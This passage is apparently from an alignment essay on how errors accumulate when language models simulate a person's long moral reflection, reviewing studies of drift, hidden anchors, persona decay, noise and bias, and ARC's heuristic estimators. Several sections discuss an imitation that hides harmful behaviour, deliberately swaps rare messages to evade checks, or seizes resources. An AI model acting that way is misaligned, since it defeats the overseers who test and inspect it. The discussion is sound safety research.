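| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting failed every time on the puzzle with 15 pieces per side but nearly always solved the longer one with 16. It failed because the shorter puzzle happened to contain positions that it consistently got wrong, not because of the number of moves. Other models mostly made errors on different positions, which suggests that combining several models could help.

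The system looks ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model then plays out the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. It then takes a vote among the remaining sequences. A bad move often causes a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. If all the initial votes agree, the system accepts the move without looking ahead, so it doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes in every call.

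For Nadia, the hard steps might be a handful of arguments that the model consistently misjudges on her behalf. Continuing the reflection would help only if the misjudgment led to something visibly wrong. But a simulated Nadia who has wrongly stopped caring about languages can go on thinking coherently for hundreds more steps.

### Drift that levels off

The most optimistic measurements come from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a model's drift in conversation settles at a finite level instead of growing without limit. The study compared the model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation so far. At each turn t, the study calculated D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when both give the same probabilities to every possible next word.

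They describe the change in D from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + noise − reminder,

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence. If g pushes high values down and low values up, D moves toward an equilibrium D*, where it stops changing on average. When the noise is never larger than n and reminders have an average strength of r,

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D₀ − D*| + (n − r)/(1 − λ),

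with λ between 0 and 1. This has the same form as the bound for Nadia when L is below 1.

Dongre and colleagues tested three small or medium-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the models rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while new instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. In the other, they played customers of a shop or an airline, with a fixed goal such as exchanging a keyboard. D did not rise steadily in either task. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average D by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's ratings of the replies by 16% to 27%.

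But D resembles ε more than it resembles the distance between two trajectories. GPT-4.1 read the conversation that the tested model had produced, including any wrong turns, and D measured how differently the two models would continue it. If a simulated Nadia's ε stayed at 0.001, her line on such a graph would be flat, even though with L = 1 and errors in one direction she would end up at the wrong end of the scale after 1,000 steps.

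The evidence for a restoring force is also weak. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in D against its current value in the rewriting data, and interpreted a negative slope as a pull toward equilibrium. But a slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the current one, and independent noise around a fixed average would produce the same slope. The fitted slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B were between −0.96 and −1.25, so the data fit a process in which divergence never built up. Eight turns are too few to tell which explanation is right. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium for two models but raised it for Llama 70B, from 14.8 to 15.7.

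Reminders suit a customer, whose goal shouldn't change during the conversation, but Nadia's views are supposed to change. Reminding the simulation at every step that she gives freedom a weight of 0.50 would keep that weight near 0.50, even though her real reflection ends at 0.45. Reminders of her memories and her way of arguing would be safer, because they needn't favor her starting view.

### Whose stable point?

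Suppose the real Nadia's reflection draws her toward 0.45, while the model's version draws her toward 0.60, and each closes 1% of the remaining distance per step. From the same starting view, the two differ by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015 after one step. The simulation recovers from disturbances, errors in its starting state fade, and every run ends near 0.60. It would pass any test of stability, but the simulated Nadia would strike down the language requirement. A pull toward a stable point keeps the result accurate only if the real Nadia's reflection leads to the same point.

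Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such pulls in groups. Three copies of a model ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds, each after seeing one other copy's answer. If the copies only averaged their opinions, the probability of a disease could never rise above the highest value any copy gave it at the start. In one group of Llama 3.1 70B copies, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every copy's starting value.

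To explain this, they gave each copy a hidden anchor b, a position that attracts it whatever the others say. An opinion x changes in each round according to

new x = x − α(x − neighbor's x) − β(x − b).

The α term moves the copy toward its neighbor, and the β term moves it toward its anchor. The values of α, β and b were estimated from 90 deliberations, 30 for each of three models. β was about 0.35 for all three models, which means that a copy closes roughly a third of the distance to its anchor each round. The anchor was close to the starting opinions for Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, but for Llama it was typically 0.33 beyond the range of those opinions.

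Only Llama's anchors were useful for prediction. When Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs and used them to predict a third, Llama's explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with about 5% for rules without a hidden anchor. For the other two models, the anchors predicted no better than those rules, or worse. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the answers alone and found nothing inside the model that corresponds to them, so the result describes only one model's behavior on one task. Diagnosis has right answers, and Llama's anchor was evidently not the right one, since its final diagnosis was correct in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

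A simulated character can also drift toward the default personality of the model playing it. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The portrayals became less faithful over time, especially when users asked for practical help instead of interviewing the character. The models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the characters' scores and toward the models' own scores without a character. This happened even though the conversations were well within the length the models could handle. A twin of Nadia that drifted in this way would finish the reflection still using her name but holding the model's default values.

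Those defaults differ between models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, a task closer to reflection than adding numbers. When neither copy had a side to defend, Grok 4.1 settled on the supportive side of a five-point scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled below the midpoint. The conversations also began with similar text, then diverged in ways typical of each model.

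When two different models debated, their final replies ended up 24% closer together, on average, than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. If different models simulated the people in CEV, the simulated society's values could depend partly on which model was most resistant to influence.

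What a model reads can also change its stated views. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after ten rounds of debate with another model. Stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% for GPT-5 and 24.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reading long political texts, without anyone trying to persuade the models, shifted Grok 4's political positions by 27.2% and GPT-5's by 13.5%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the shift was error, because the questions have no answer key and no people did the same debates or reading for comparison. But if the same book shifts the views of one simulation of Nadia twice as much as those of another, at least one of the simulations is inaccurate.

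### How much of the error is noise?

Anchors and fading characters are biases, which rerunning the simulation won't remove, whereas noise would average out over many runs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, measured how much of each there is in long reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models answer the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

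error = bias² + variance.

Here bias is the gap between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers vary around that average. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming problems with automatic tests, and questions about AI safety.

On every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty didn't fully explain this pattern. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. As models got larger, this share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

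Averaging over repeated runs should reduce the variance in simulated reflection. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts. They note that an AI acting in the world often can't average this way, because it can't undo its actions and start again. A simulated reflection can restart from step 0 as often as the computing budget allows.

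Averaging did not reduce the bias, however. Suppose 80% of the squared error in Nadia's endpoint is variance and 20% is bias. Averaging 32 runs reduces the variance to 2.5% of the original total, so 22.5% remains, nearly all of it bias. The typical distance from the right endpoint falls only by about half. Bias can also grow over a long run while variance makes up a rising share of the error, because variance can grow faster.

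The models date from summer 2025, and the tasks differ from reflection in a way that affects the result. Bias is a distance from a target, so measuring it requires knowing the target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but not how far the average was from the right one. Similarly, someone who reran Nadia's reflection a thousand times could measure the variation in its conclusions but not their bias.

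## How much approximation the target can tolerate

Nobody can measure the bias in Nadia's endpoint, but an engineer can still work out how much bias would be too much. The tolerance is the largest error in the simulation that still leaves the resulting goal acceptable. On the language requirement, Nadia's tolerance is at most about 0.1, since the real Nadia at 0.45 keeps the requirement and a simulated Nadia at 0.55 strikes it down. If we call the tolerance Δ and solve the recurrence for ε, we get an error budget for each step:

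ε ≤ Δ(L − 1) / (Lᵀ − 1),

or Δ/T when L is exactly 1. The table gives the budgets for ending within 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Each column assumes that there are no errors of the other kinds, and the random errors stay within 0.1 in about 95% of runs.

| Growth factor L | Same direction every time | Random, typical size | Starting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.007 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.1 |
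| 1.01 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000035 | 0.000005 |

Nobody can yet show that a model meets any of these budgets for bias. Pohl and colleagues' data do not rule out a bias of 0.02 per update, which is 20 times the largest budget in the bias column. Detecting a bias of 0.001 would take roughly 300,000 real updates, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the bias. Checking the budget for L = 1 would therefore take about 30 million updates, and checking the one for L = 1.01 would take more than 100 trillion.

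The budgets also depend on how much thinking counts as a step. If we divide the same reflection into 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 and L is 1, each step has to be ten times as accurate. Reading three comments is a very small step, and centuries of reflection would contain far more than a thousand steps of that size.

Tolerance also differs between questions. If Nadia would change her mind about the language requirement at 0.47, her tolerance on that question is only 0.02, and every budget for it shrinks to a fifth. But she would presumably oppose torture at any weight, so no error in the weight could make her endorse it. An AI could therefore rely on some of her conclusions much earlier than others.

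### What has to be close to what

These budgets represent Nadia's view as one number, but a simulated person can resemble a real one in what they write, how they reason, their character, or what they ultimately want. A close match in one doesn't guarantee a close match in the others.

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how exact an imitation has to be, as part of an argument about Christiano's plan to build a powerful system from many imitations of people. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he wanted to know how fast this guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact.

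He was mainly worried about hidden behavior. Someone who asks an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes can easily check that it solves them, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a person who would never add such behavior wouldn't add it either, but an inexact imitation might.

Yudkowsky thought the amount of approximation the target can tolerate depends on the kind. Even if the imitation's outputs were close to the person's by some numerical measure, he expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if something intelligent chose the small differences. For example, changing one "may" to "must" in a long document by Nadia would barely affect that measure, but it could turn a permission into a requirement.

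Yudkowsky thought the guarantee would hold up well if the imitation were exactly like Christiano except five IQ points less clever, because a slightly duller Christiano still wouldn't hide phone signals in a program. But if we knew only that the imitation passed a Turing test, there would be no guarantee at all, because such a test rules out only the differences that people can notice.

Most tests of digital twins compare outputs, so they measure the kind of closeness that Yudkowsky trusted least. The case he found reassuring is also less reassuring when the target is idealized values than when the system writes programs. A slightly less clever Nadia would not plot against anyone, but she might miss the objection at step 300 that turns the real Nadia back toward 0.45, and so reach the wrong final goal despite having the right character.

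Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem of hidden extras, but he didn't think it was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He expected imperfect imitations to make mistakes in many situations, and wanted a design in which being less capable didn't make them less safe. That design would depend mainly on two other safeguards. In one, a smarter overseer inspects the imitation's internal workings for signs that an action has a harmful hidden purpose. In the other, engineers look for situations in which the imitation would behave very badly, or for proof that there are none. Christiano said that if someone convinced him that either safeguard was impossible, he would largely give up on the approach.

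Both safeguards look for harmful intent. Neither would find anything wrong with a simulated Nadia who sincerely argued her way to 0.55.

Yudkowsky also estimated how hard it would be to catch a bad imitation by checking its predictions against a real person. Suppose the imitation deliberately replaces one message in a million with a different one. To do so, it must move a millionth of its probability from what the person would write to the replacements, so each check multiplies its odds by about 1 − 10⁻⁶. The odds fall to 37% of their original value after a million checks, about 1/1,100 after seven million, and about a millionth after 14 million, which is the reduction needed if there are a million imitations to choose from. If each check requires a day of someone's thinking, 14 million checks take about 38,000 years. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a fixed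 number of checks for each bad imitation.

### A less demanding standard

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the imitator that asks for help when its models disagree, consider imperfect imitation much less dangerous. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone and easy to tell from a human. Since training pushes an advanced imitator to avoid such detectable differences, they think anyone who predicts this kind of disaster needs a very careful argument.

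One argument that Cohen and Hutter reject is based on a 2008 text by Yudkowsky. It says that a program may have to decide what to focus on in order to predict a person well, and that the part making this decision would have the goal of predicting accurately and might seize the world's resources to pursue it. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever seen its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. To believe that its choices also affect things outside the computer, it would need a more complicated picture of the world, which nothing in its experience supports. They conclude that it would have no reason to try to seize resources.

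Even if this is right, it sets a much lower standard than Nadia's target does. An imitator can be safe in this sense and still be wrong about everything that distinguishes Nadia from her neighbors. Cohen and Hutter's argument also concerns an imitator acting like a person. In an idealized-value target, a far more powerful system optimizes the world for the simulated person's conclusion, which no human has ever been able to do.

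A later online discussion considered Bob, a person everyone trusts. If engineers could run a copy of his mind at a million times normal speed, in one year the copy would have a million years to work out how to make AI safe. Nobody can copy a brain, so the engineers would instead train a model to respond as Bob does and speed up the model.

Yudkowsky objected that copies accurate enough for this would arrive many years too late, because dangerous AI is easier to build. He expected less accurate Bobs to fail disastrously once they were doing vast amounts of work. Another participant took this to mean that even random copying errors would be enough to cause such failures, and Yudkowsky said that was closer to his view. He added that doing complicated enough things with Bob would break even a faithful simulation of him, because it would break the real Bob too. He thought HCH would fail long before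 that point.

If a thousand years alone with copies of herself would drive the real Nadia mad, reducing the simulation's errors would not help. She would need different conditions, such as more rest or other company.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose proposal had started the discussion, agreed that a model isn't safe to build on just because it behaves like Bob. Its real goal might be something else that has so far produced the same behavior. He wanted a model whose actual goal was to imitate Bob, and thought some fairly simple designs could pursue this goal safely. Even a model whose goal was to imitate Nadia would have to guess how she would respond at step 900.

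### Fragile minds and indirect definitions

One critic of Christiano's approach argued on the forum LessWrong that human minds are too fragile to define a target. A drug, a small tumor or damage to part of the frontal lobe can change someone's moral judgments. Evolution has made brains robust against problems that animals face, such as aging and minor injuries, but a digital mind could change in ways that no animal brain ever has. Engineers might copy the brain at the wrong level of detail, or build a model that behaves like the person but works differently inside. Nobody could predict how such a model would respond to new surroundings.

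Some of the examples were overstated. One commenter noted that even for well-known brain injuries, researchers are poor at predicting the effects on a particular person. But the general worry still applies to a model of Nadia.

Christiano replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify. If a slightly wrong model of a mind makes bad predictions, observing the person will quickly rule it out. This works well against large faults. If a fault made the simulated Nadia violent, she would probably fail the first interview. But the error budget is about small faults, and a model with a bias of 0.0001 per step makes almost perfect predictions, so observation would not quickly rule it out.

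His other reply was that designers should use a rough description of people to define the goal indirectly, rather than describe values directly in words or by describing a mind. For example, they could tell the AI to do whatever people want, and to ask them when the time comes. He considered such targets much less fragile, even if the asking happens inside a hypothetical simulation.

A simulated Nadia at 0.35 and another at 0.55 would disagree about the language requirement, but both might well recommend asking the real Nadia before doing anything irreversible. Many people slightly different from Nadia would give that advice, so a simulation can be fairly inaccurate and still arrive at it. The simulation must be much more accurate when the AI relies on it to settle the language requirement itself.

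How fragile a set of values is also depends on how someone writes it down. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a description of what people value. This changes essentially one bit, but optimizing the result produces the worst possible outcome. Usually, though, small changes have small effects. If Nadia's loss were the squared distance between an AI's policy and her ideal of 0.45, her loss from an AI that aimed for 0.46 would be only 0.0001. Designers can choose a representation in which likely mistakes tend to have small effects, at least if they know which mistakes are likely.

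### What an optimizer does with errors

Random errors are often harmless. An image classifier can learn to read handwritten digits even if its training data include twenty randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Each set of 21 images of the same digit then has, on average, three correct labels and two of each wrong digit, and a large enough dataset makes the difference clear. But if the people labeling the images always mistake a certain kind of 4 for a 9, the classifier will learn to make the same mistake.

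Using a model of Nadia to choose between possible futures is more dangerous, because the AI searches for the future that the model scores highest. Suppose it considers a million futures whose true values to Nadia vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are random with the same standard deviation. The future with the highest score gets that score partly from its true value and partly from a favorable error, but on average it still has about 70% of the value of the best future available.

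Now suppose the model has no random errors but overrates a single future by 20 points, perhaps because that future comes with a story that exploits a flaw in how the model responds to stories. The average error across the million futures is only 0.00002, and someone picking at random would almost never pick the overrated one. But the AI picks it every time, because no other future scores much above 5. On average, that future is no better than one chosen at random.

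A less powerful AI that considered only a thousand futures would have one chance in a thousand of encountering the flaw. How much error the target can tolerate therefore depends on how hard the AI searches, and a model accurate enough for an adviser may not be accurate enough for a system that controls the future. Random errors can also become dangerous if very large ones are more common than they would be under a bell curve, since the search will find those too.

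Optimization does little harm if the AI's estimate of a future's value is never off by more than a small amount δ. The AI can then overrate the future it chooses by at most δ and underrate the best future by at most δ, so the chosen future is at most 2δ worse than the best one, however hard the AI searches. This condition is difficult to meet because the bound must hold even for futures unlike anything in the data, where a model of Nadia is most likely to be wrong.

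### Small errors in a model of a person

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies the closely related problem of how much errors in a model of human behavior affect what an AI infers people want. The AI watches what someone does and infers what they want, which in this field means a set of numbers called reward parameters. To do this, it needs a model of how people with given wants behave, and no such model is perfect.

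In the worst case, a tiny error in the AI's model of how a person behaves can make it badly wrong about what that person wants. If actions are continuous, like a steering angle, then for any set of observed actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half of the largest error possible.

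The proof changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions the AI observed. For example, an angle of exactly 12.3 degrees is one of infinitely many, so making it unusually likely barely changes the person's overall behavior, but it completely changes what the AI concludes from seeing that angle. Real people's quirks don't match the data in this way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

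They also found a condition that prevents it, called strong log-concavity. Take the logarithm of the probability that a person chooses some action, and plot it against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downward everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the model and the person,

where the divergence measures how much their probabilities for each action differ. If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.01 on average, so the parameters are typically within 0.1 of the truth. A better model guarantees a better bound, although halving the typical distance requires a quarter of the divergence.

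Roughly, the condition means that if strengthening a want has made an action less attractive, strengthening it further can't make the action more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate more. In experiments with small grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, including some with data from real players, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

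Moral views may not always shift in one direction as a person cares more about something. If Nadia cared very little about a dying language, she would oppose compulsory lessons. If she cared somewhat more, she might support them. If she cared a great deal, she might oppose them again because she had learned that children come to hate a language that adults force on them. An AI that saw her oppose the lessons could conclude that she cares very little when she actually cares a great deal.

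The reassuring bound also has limits that matter for long reflection. It averages over the situations the person encounters, so it doesn't restrict errors in states that nobody has reached. It also applies only to the inferred wants, not to the results of acting on them. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments amplify small disagreements between the inferred and the true reward, so they couldn't bound the harm without knowing where the AI would use the inferred reward. An AI that can rearrange the world has a good chance of finding or creating such an environment.

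### Targets that can bear some error

If engineers can't make the simulation accurate enough, they can try to choose a target that needs less accuracy. For example, they could accept any endpoint in a set of good enough ones. If every weight from 0.30 to 0.60 would lead to a decent future, a simulated Nadia who ends at 0.55 does no harm, and the tolerance is the distance from the real endpoint to the edge of the set. This works best when the goal is to get enough of something or to prevent something. A great many futures contain no torture, so a model that is wrong about most of Nadia's values could still find one. An AI that tried to create as much as possible of what she valued most would need a far more accurate model.

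The drawback is that the result is no longer specifically hers. Someone also has to decide which endpoints are acceptable, and if people could do that reliably in advance, they would have less need for the reflection. If they accept only endpoints that seem decent today, they may exclude the moral discoveries that the reflection was meant to produce.

Staying close to the starting point has the same drawback in a stronger form. Suppose the AI moves only half as far from Nadia's initial 0.50 as the simulation does, and her real endpoint is 0.45. If the simulation wrongly ends at 0.55, the AI uses 0.525 and misses by 0.075 instead of 0.1. If the simulation correctly ends at 0.45, the AI uses 0.475 and misses by 0.025 instead of 0. Stopping the reflection early is another way to stay close. With L = 1, a reflection of 100 steps can tolerate ten times as much bias per step as one of 1,000.

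Yudkowsky's 2004 text calls a version of this idea distance. A conclusion is at a short distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and at a medium distance if they would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because human guesses about others are unreliable and people are too fond of interfering. But he wanted an AI to look beyond short distances, far enough to find practices that seem harmless now and that people will later see as crimes, as happened with slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

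Yudkowsky's solution was to require less certainty for preventing things than for causing them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Both spread and distance should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that".

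The same rules apply to agreement between people. An AI needs more agreement to steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes than to rule a narrow range out. In an example on Arbital, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about much else. The strength and consistency of preferences also count. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, self-contradictory one held by 60%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of self-contradiction "muddle".

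Requiring agreement keeps some errors from changing the outcome. Suppose the AI abolishes language requirements only if 90% of people would support this after reflection. If 50% really would, and a bias in the models adds 10 percentage points, the estimate is 60% and the requirements stay. If 85% really would, the same bias raises the estimate to 95% and the AI abolishes them.

An AI that waits for agreement can't act on anything people would continue to disagree about, and waiting can itself do harm. A language with four speakers, for example, can disappear while the AI waits. Yudkowsky noticed another problem soon after writing the rules. If every large change needs wide agreement, then so does correcting the programmers' original mistakes, and a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to abolish if people must first compromise on how to do it. He therefore decided that these rules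 should be part of the starting design only if they didn't make that design hard to revise.

He hoped to make the whole design tolerate error by letting it rewrite itself. The programmers need only a procedure good enough to work out what procedure people would want instead. If each revision halved the remaining error (a growth factor of 0.5), a procedure that started 0.1 away from the ideal would be within 0.001 of it after seven revisions.

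Whether revision corrects a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. If a procedure models Nadia with random lapses of memory, the simulated Nadia might well recommend a successor with a better memory. But if a procedure gives moving stories too little weight, the people it simulates would see little reason to give them more, and would approve a successor with the same fault. Relying on revision means the programmers don't have to be right at the start, but they give up any outside check on where the revisions lead.

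### What counts as a valid approximation

All these designs assume that we can tell a good approximation from a bad one. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted this in a discussion of Christiano's proposal. She thought the proposal was worth exploring, but pointed out that predicting a very long deliberation exactly may take too much computation. The designers would then have to define a valid approximate prediction, which may be hard without first specifying the goal in some other way.

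Suppose one simulation of Nadia gets her weight on freedom almost exactly right, at 0.46, but loses her belief that nobody should destroy the recordings of dead languages. Another ends at 0.50 and keeps all her other beliefs. Which is closer to the real endpoint depends on how much the recordings matter compared with 0.04 of weight on freedom. That depends on Nadia's values after reflection, which the simulations were supposed to determine.

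Christiano agreed that exact predictions were infeasible, but his rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility doesn't need them. The rule automatically gives serious errors more weight, because the AI judges each possible outcome by the values Nadia would have in it.

This changes the question from what a good approximation is to what reasonable uncertainty is. Ordinary probability theory doesn't answer the new question, because the outcome of a precisely defined deliberation is a mathematical fact, and the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the mathematical consequences of its beliefs.

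The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment, has tried to describe what makes an estimate of such quantities good. It studies heuristic estimators, hypothetical programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments they receive. For example, someone might want to estimate the sum of twenty digits, the sixth digit after the decimal point in the square root of each whole number from 101 to 120. Before calculating any of them, they should guess 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. After learning that the first digit is 5, they should raise the estimate to 90.5, and after learning that the second is 4, they should lower it to 90.

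ARC proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Someone who says 90 but expects to say 95 after more calculation should say 95 now. Similarly, if a quick simulation of Nadia gives 0.55, and the AI can predict that a more thorough one would give about 0.50, then 0.55 isn't a valid approximation.

This is attractive because engineers could test it without the real Nadia. They could run quick and thorough versions of her first hundred steps many times and look for a pattern in the differences. If, after a moving story, the quick version always gave freedom more weight than the thorough version did, they would know its shortcuts were biased and could correct the bias. But the test wouldn't reveal any fault that both versions shared.

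ARC has not managed to turn the principle into a satisfactory definition. One attempt concerns the estimator's opinion of its own later estimates. Write G(Y | Π) for its estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set taken from Π. The requirement is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator's best guess about the estimate it would give with more arguments should be its current estimate. An estimator could satisfy this requirement by repeating its current estimate, however bad, whenever someone asked about its future one. The requirement also does little to help find a good estimator, since even the simplest cases of the requirement involve the estimator's own code.

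The other attempt uses actual errors. Over some range of problems, the estimator's errors should average zero and be unrelated to any feature X that it could have taken into account:

average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X = 0.

Suppose Y is 2a + 3b, where a and b vary randomly around zero, and the estimator always returns 3b. Its errors average zero, so it looks unbiased, but every error equals 2a, so anyone who knows a can predict it exactly. Nadia's model could have a similar fault if it always erred toward freedom after a story and toward culture after a statistic, and these errors cancelled overall. This would matter as soon as her simulated reflection included more stories than statistics, or the reverse.

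Statisticians can often remove such patterns with linear regression, which finds the best weights for combining several predictors. ARC showed that even for some simple and natural problems, finding the exact weights is as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known efficient algorithm. In another problem, regression can give a negative estimate for a quantity that cannot be negative, while a more sensible combination of the same predictors fails the requirement. ARC therefore rejected this definition too and left the question open.

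A good definition would be directly useful in repeated distillation. Suppose engineers trust a slow model and have trained a fast one that gives similar answers on familiar questions but might go wrong on an unfamiliar one. ARC's idea, called safe distillation, is to find an explanation of why the two models agree on familiar questions and give it to a heuristic estimator, along with a record of the fast model's calculations on the new question. If the explanation still applies, the estimator predicts that the slow model would give the same answer. If it doesn't, the estimator may still be able to predict the slow model's answer.

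For Nadia, this could show when a fast simulation had stopped tracking a slow one, perhaps at step 400, without running the slow one that far. It would need a heuristic estimator, which nobody has built, and a slow model that people had good reason to trust at step 400.
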